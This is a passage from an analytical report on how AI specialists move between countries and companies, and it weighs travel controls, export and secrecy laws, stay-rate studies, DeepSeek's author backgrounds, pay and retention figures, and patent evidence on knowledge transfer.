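The Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, which parliament passed in March 2024, requires many former members of the armed forces and former defence officials to get permission before they work for a foreign military or government. The defence minister must refuse if the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. Other citizens and permanent residents also need permission to train a foreign military in certain tactics or technologies. Anyone who does such work or training without permission faces up to 20 years in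 prison. Work for some close partners, including the United States and Britain, is exempt.

For AI, the separate offence of training others may matter more than the restriction on former officials. An engineer who built targeting software at a private company may never have worked for the defence department, but she could teach a foreign army to use such software. The law would be harder to apply if she worked for a foreign technology company that later sold her product to the army, since she might not know who the customer was.

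Unlike a non-compete, the Australian law leaves most civilian jobs open. A former defence scientist can join a hospital or a crop-photography business without asking the minister, so the law can work alongside a redirection programme. But licensing can become a formality. Retired members of the US armed forces also need approval to work for foreign governments, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2022 that officials had approved about 95% of more than 500 requests since 2015. Some applicants may have been harmless, and other people may have decided not to apply because they expected a refusal, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the system works.

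### Whether travel barriers make people leave earlier

Travel restrictions can stop a specialist who is about to take a secret abroad, but they also give younger people a reason to leave before the state considers them important. Bloomberg's May report suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers.

Suppose 1,000 young engineers start work in China, and 100 of them later become important enough to need approval to travel. Without this requirement, 10 of those 100 would emigrate, and the requirement stops 8 of them. If the prospect of needing approval makes an extra 10 of the original 1,000 (1%) leave early, the requirement drives away 10 people and keeps 8. It keeps more people than it drives away only if fewer than 0.8% of the 1,000 leave early because of it.

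However, the 8 senior people would have taken their employers' latest methods with them, while most of the 10 young engineers would have had little to reveal. A government that mainly wanted to protect this year's secrets might accept that exchange, but one that wanted a strong AI industry in ten years might regret it, because some of the young engineers could have become its best researchers.

No published data test this trade-off for AI specialists in China. The approval requirement is too recent for career records to show much, and outsiders don't know who is on the list. Researchers could eventually compare young AI engineers with similar engineers in fields without travel controls, before and after May 2026. They would have to account for changes in pay and for foreign visa rules, which also affect who can leave. Data on where AI specialists move can show whether more are leaving, but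 not whether the travel rules are the reason.

East Germany provides a historical comparison, though a distant one. As fears grew that the government would close the border to West Berlin, departures rose from about 19,000 in June 1961 to about 30,000 in July. After the border closed in August, very few people could leave. This suggests that people hurry to leave when they expect a barrier, and that a strict enough barrier still stops most of those who remain. But China's AI controls let young people avoid the barrier by leaving before they become senior, whereas East Germany closed its border to nearly everyone at once.

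The inventors who left Michigan after it began to enforce non-competes are a closer comparison in one way, because the restriction came from their jobs. But they could move freely to another state without needing a visa or a new language.

Hiring at Manus is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The company opened 17 jobs in Beijing in October, and Xiao said it had received more than a thousand applications in a day after launching a new version of its agent. That doesn't suggest people are afraid to work for a company whose founders the state had recently barred from leaving the country. But the figure comes from a founder, and applicants for ordinary jobs may not expect to become important enough to face travel controls.

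### Freedom of movement and scientific exchange

A travel ban affects far more of a person's life than a rule about what she may disclose. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this freedom by law when necessary for purposes such as national security. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

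By this standard, bans on people who have broken a published rule are easier to defend than an unpublished approval list, as long as those people can challenge the decision. Restrictions on relatives are harder to justify, because a child usually has no secrets to reveal. Such restrictions may work by making it harder for a whole family to emigrate, in which case the state would be restricting one person to influence another.

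Researchers who have to ask officials before each conference may decline invitations even when they could get approval, and foreign colleagues may stop planning projects that depend on their visits. Less travel reduces careless talk abroad, but also what Chinese researchers learn from others, which could hurt companies that are trying to catch up. American scrutiny of scientists with ties to China has already discouraged some joint work.

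Travel restrictions also provide only partial secrecy. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods and release their model weights, so keeping their engineers in the country mainly protects tacit knowledge and anything the companies have chosen not to publish. The American research exemption does less harm to scientific exchange because it lets scientists discuss work they intend to publish, but it does not prevent foreign militaries from learning from the published papers.

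## Where AI specialists go and what makes them stay

Governments restrict travel or offer visas because they expect the movement of specialists to affect which countries can build advanced AI. That expectation is hard to check because no public register lists AI specialists. Researchers have to piece careers together from records kept for other purposes.

### How researchers track careers

| Source | Method | Who is missing |
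|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Take the authors of one year's papers and look up where they work later | People at companies that publish little |
| Career profiles | Reconstruct careers from online profiles or from the institutions named on papers | People without a profile, and people whose records are mixed up with a namesake's |
| Doctoral surveys | Ask graduates where they live some years after their doctorate | People without a doctorate, or with one from another country |
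| Payroll records | Link people to the wages their employers report to the state | Contractors, and anyone who has gone abroad |

All four can be used to calculate a stay rate:

stay rate = people from the group who are still there ÷ people in the group at the start

AI specialists can move to another country or another employer. Payroll records are the most complete source on moves within one country. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to American payroll records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They found that researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company then wrote 65% fewer papers a year. A study that relies on papers therefore loses track of many people just after they move, and can't show whether they emigrated, joined a secretive company or left research. American payroll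 records show the new job only if it is in the United States.

Comparisons between countries based on conference papers can also be misleading. The Economist points out that Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to present at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, because their universities reward conference papers with promotions. Many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little.

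### How the choice of group changes the result

Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers finish doctorates in the United States. Five years later, 900 still live there and 100 have returned to China. A Chinese company hires 40 of those who returned and publishes a paper whose authors include them and 10 of the researchers who stayed in the United States.

Following all 1,000 graduates gives a stay rate of 90%. Starting from the company's paper gives 20%, because only 10 of its 50 authors with American experience are still in America. Both calculations are correct, but the 20% reflects whom the company works with, so only the 90% measures how likely a graduate is to stay.

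The best-known studies of Chinese AI researchers differ in the same way.

| Group | Period | Still in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese students with an American doctorate in AI | Five years after graduation, data to 2018 | 91% |
| Chinese researchers at American institutions with a paper at NeurIPS 2019 | 2019 to 2025 | 87% |
| DeepSeek authors who had ever had an American affiliation | Whole careers, to early 2025 | 31% |

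The 91% figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. People have used the other two rows to support opposite conclusions about whether the United States is losing its Chinese specialists.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, followed up an earlier sample of 675 NeurIPS authors. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

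Because the group has only 100 people, the true rate for similar researchers could be anywhere between about 79% and 92%. If 87% stayed over six years and departures were spread evenly, about 2.3% left each year. The group includes only people who were already established in America in 2019, so the rate doesn't measure how many younger researchers stayed or never came.

The result is compatible with the 75% rise in departures of China-born scientists that Xie and colleagues found after 2018. If 2% of a group normally left each year, a 75% rise would bring that to 3.5%, and most of the group would still be there several years later. Xie and colleagues also covered every field of science, and AI researchers have had unusually good prospects in America.

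A stay rate counts everyone equally, although one person can matter far more than another. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and has since raised more than a billion dollars. Another of the ten also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. The 87% stay rate may therefore do little to reassure a government worried about competition, though nobody knows what Yang's colleagues in China would have built without him.

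Arrivals have changed more than departures. In the 2019 sample, 59% of all authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the analysis with authors from NeurIPS 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang report that by then the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. People with a first degree from China made up nearly half of the authors, up from 29%. More of them seem to be staying in China from the start, but part of the change may reflect the publishing incentives that The Economist describes.

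Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a broader group, people in 21 countries who publish AI research or invent AI systems. It measures net flow, or arrivals minus departures. America's net flow was still positive in 2025 but had fallen by 92% since its peak in 2022. More departures, and not only fewer arrivals, could explain that fall. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, for example, a rise in departures to 976 would cut net flow by 92%, from 300 to 24, with no change in arrivals. The data exclude specialists in China, so they are a poor guide to how many people Chinese companies attract.

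India had the largest net loss of AI authors and inventors in 2025. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) also ranks India as the largest net exporter of highly skilled workers, with about 357,000 departures and 132,000 arrivals, but it covers every field, so it is weak evidence about AI specialists.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 contributors to the first five papers from DeepSeek, a successful Chinese AI company. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to find where each person had worked or studied, and found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been at an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States, and 15 of them appeared to be there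 still.

The Hoover Institution (2026) updated the study in June 2026 to cover seven papers and 356 authors. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the 13 people who had spent at least five years in the United States, most had returned to China, and a longer stay did not make someone more likely to remain.

Some of these careers probably belong to other people, because OpenAlex has to match papers to authors and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and drug companies, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although press profiles say he studied and built his career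 in China.

Such errors tend to add foreign institutions to the records of people who were never at one. The true share of authors trained only in China may therefore be higher than the studies found, and the figures for authors who returned from America are less reliable. The author lists also include people who did not design models. Of the 197 contributors to DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

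Even with these faults, the studies are good evidence that a capable team can form largely without foreign training. Limiting departures from the United States would not have affected the 145 people who had apparently never worked or studied outside China. But foreign experience was more common in the core of the team. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only 10 had a purely Chinese record, though some of the others may have had no record at all. Training at home did not cut DeepSeek's staff off from foreign know-how, since they could read foreign papers and use foreign chips.

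### What people say and what they do

In a March 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. As in Xie and colleagues' survey, unhappy people may have been more likely to answer. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 2.3% left each year. Although the two groups differ, the gap shows that stated intentions predict moves poorly.

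Surveys are more useful for learning what people consider when choosing where to live. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot et al., 2021) draws on the same 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers that asked about military work. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where researchers wanted to live, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half considered a country's immigration policy important.

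The clearest evidence from actual job moves is about pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in American industry earned at least $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. At universities, the cutoff for the top 1% rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Over roughly the same period, the share of AI researchers who worked in industry grew from 48% to 68%. Those who moved from a university to a company ended up earning 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

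Pay may not have been the only reason for these moves. The movers were mostly young and went mainly to large, established companies, which also have far more computing power than a university. Payroll records can't show whether someone would have moved for the computing power alone. In a 2022 survey of more than 400 AI researchers, Micah Musser and colleagues found that a shortage of skilled people held back more projects than a shortage of computing power did. But the survey was done before ChatGPT, and today a researcher can hardly train a leading language model outside a large company.

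Foreign specialists can accept a job offer only if they can get a visa. Britta Glennon found that American companies that could not get enough H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. A visa limit can therefore move the work to another country along with the worker. Delays are a less visible problem. Sheehan and Zhuang describe Chinese students who waited so long for visa renewals that they could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Permanent residence would remove much of this uncertainty, and in the United States it also ends the need for a deemed-export licence.

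Many scientists also accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Scott Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), compared the job offers that individual young biologists received. Employers that let scientists publish offered the same person about a quarter less. AI researchers may feel the same, but in Akcigit and colleagues' data, those who moved to companies gave up much of their publishing for higher pay.

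Letting staff publish can also make them easier to poach. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with those whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the paper itself probably attracted the offers. An employer that forbids publication hides its best people from competitors, but has to compensate them for the restriction with higher pay or in some other way.

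The effects of mission and colleagues are harder to measure because they are difficult to separate from those of the rest of the job. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered AI researchers some of the largest pay packages in the industry to join its new superintelligence laboratory. *Wired* reported in August that at least two had left within about a month and returned to OpenAI, but outsiders don't know whether they went back for the research, the people or a better offer. Some of those who resigned over defence contracts in 2026 gave up income, which is stronger evidence that mission matters to them, though they were few.

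### Moving between AI companies

Specialists change employers much more often than they change countries. In 2025, SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, used career profiles to estimate how many recent recruits AI companies had kept over two years.

| Company | Two-year retention | Implied yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
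| Meta | 64% | 20% |

If people left at a steady rate, as the last column assumes, these companies lost staff roughly five to nine times as fast as the United States lost the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. The comparison is rough because new recruits anywhere are more likely to leave than people with long careers. A venture capital firm also has some interest in making retention look like a contest, because it advises young companies on hiring.

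These differences don't prove that Anthropic treats its staff better, because it was younger and growing faster than Google or Meta, and many employees owned shares that were rising quickly in value. Someone who expects those shares to double has a good financial reason to stay, whatever they think of the company's mission.

DeepSeek appears to have kept most of its team. Its report on the V4 model, published in April 2026, marks 10 of nearly 300 research and engineering contributors, about 3%, as having left. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026), a Chinese newspaper counted at least five core researchers who had left since mid-2025, from areas including base models and reasoning. The 3% is not comparable to SignalFire's figures, because it covers only people who worked on V4 and left before the report appeared. It also gives every departure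 equal weight, although losing five core researchers could do more harm than losing fifty others.

Of the moves that can spread know-how, those between companies in the same city are the most frequent and the least regulated. A researcher who leaves a San Francisco company for a local competitor needs no visa or travel permit, and California courts will not enforce a non-compete against her.

### Military and government technical units

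A government unit can rarely match a company's pay, so it has to offer interesting problems, influence or a sense of public service. The Pentagon built the Defense Digital Service on this idea in 2015, to bring in technologists for limited periods. Its small team worked on problems such as detecting drones and tracking aid to Ukraine.

In April 2025 *Politico* reported that nearly all of the unit's staff were resigning, which would effectively close it. They blamed pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. The director, Jennifer Hay, said her staff had stayed that long because they expected DOGE to call on them for its plans to modernise government, but it had not.

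Their salaries had been below the market rate for years, and they left only when they lost influence over the work. This suggests that influence had helped to keep them, but the government was also offering its employees several months' pay to resign and threatening layoffs, which may also have led them to leave. Their resignations from the Pentagon can't be counted as moves into civilian work without knowing where each person went, since a defence contractor would value the same experience.

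Armed forces, unlike companies, can also require people to serve for a set time. Training the most advanced military cyber operators can take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a person. When GAO reviewed this training in 2022, the Navy and the Air Force required three more years of service in return, the Marine Corps had no such rule, and the Army's was unclear. GAO concluded that the Army and the Marine Corps could not be sure of an adequate return on what they spent. A service obligation delays departures but gives people no reason to stay once it ends, and it may deter applicants who have good civilian offers.

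Some governments now try to use specialists without employing them full-time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, from Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab, part-time officers in its reserve while they kept their company jobs. They were also advising the army, but a study of careers would count all four as civilians, so career data can miss military work.

### Why a job move is not a leak

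Most people who change jobs take only general skills with them, which the law lets them use. A move transfers a secret capability only if the person knows something the new employer doesn't, reveals or uses it there, and so helps the employer build something sooner than it otherwise could have. The studies of AI careers show where people went, but none shows what they knew, what their new employers learned, or whether that knowledge helped the employers build anything sooner.

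To link a specialist's move to a change in her new employer's AI capabilities, a researcher would need to know which methods she had worked with, when she moved, and how the employer's models changed afterwards. The researcher would also need to compare the employer with a similar company that did not hire such a specialist. Suppose the employer needed 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score before she arrived and 40 a year later, while the similar company went from 100 to 50. The employer became 2.5 times as efficient and the other company twice as efficient, so the recruit might account for the remaining factor of 1.25 (2.5 ÷ 2).

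A company that hires a well-known researcher often buys more chips and hires other people at the same time, so she might account for none of the gain that follows. Even if she caused all of it, it could have come from her skill rather than her old employer's secrets. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the old employer's documents with the new employer's code and training records. The two companies would normally allow this only under a court order, or perhaps if an auditor they both trusted did it.

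### What patents show about inventors who move

The closest measured parallel is in patents. A patent names its inventors and cites the earlier patents it builds on. If a company starts citing an inventor's old patents more often after hiring her, she has probably brought some of the knowledge with her.

In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal tested whether companies cite an inventor's earlier patents more often after hiring her. They matched each of those patents with a similar one by someone who had not moved to the same company, then compared how often the company cited each patent before and after the move. Hiring the inventor increased citations of her earlier patents by about 219%, so a company that would otherwise have cited them 10 times cited them about 32 times.

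Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work in new patents, and her share fell surprisingly slowly over the years. New colleagues did learn from her, but much of the knowledge stayed with her, as one would expect if part of it was tacit. A company that hires one researcher from a competitor may therefore gain the use of her ideas quickly but be unable to continue as well if she leaves.

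Knowledge also flows back to the places people leave. In *Gone but not forgotten* (2006), Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale found that inventors cited someone's patents about 50% more if she had once lived in their area than if she never had, presumably because former colleagues stay in touch. A country may thus keep learning from a specialist who leaves, and it gives up those contacts if it prevents her from leaving.

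Citations are an imperfect measure of learning. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found that patent examiners, not inventors, added about two-thirds of the citations on an average American patent. Singh and Agrawal's comparison reduces this problem, because examiners should treat the two similar patents alike.

The larger problem for AI is that patents are public. The studies measure how people spread knowledge that anyone could have read, but a company worried about leaks is concerned with methods it has never disclosed. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers obtained 530% more patents after moving to industry, but this mostly reflects how rarely academics patent. The chance of obtaining any patent rose by only 6 percentage points, so patents leave out most of these researchers' work in industry.
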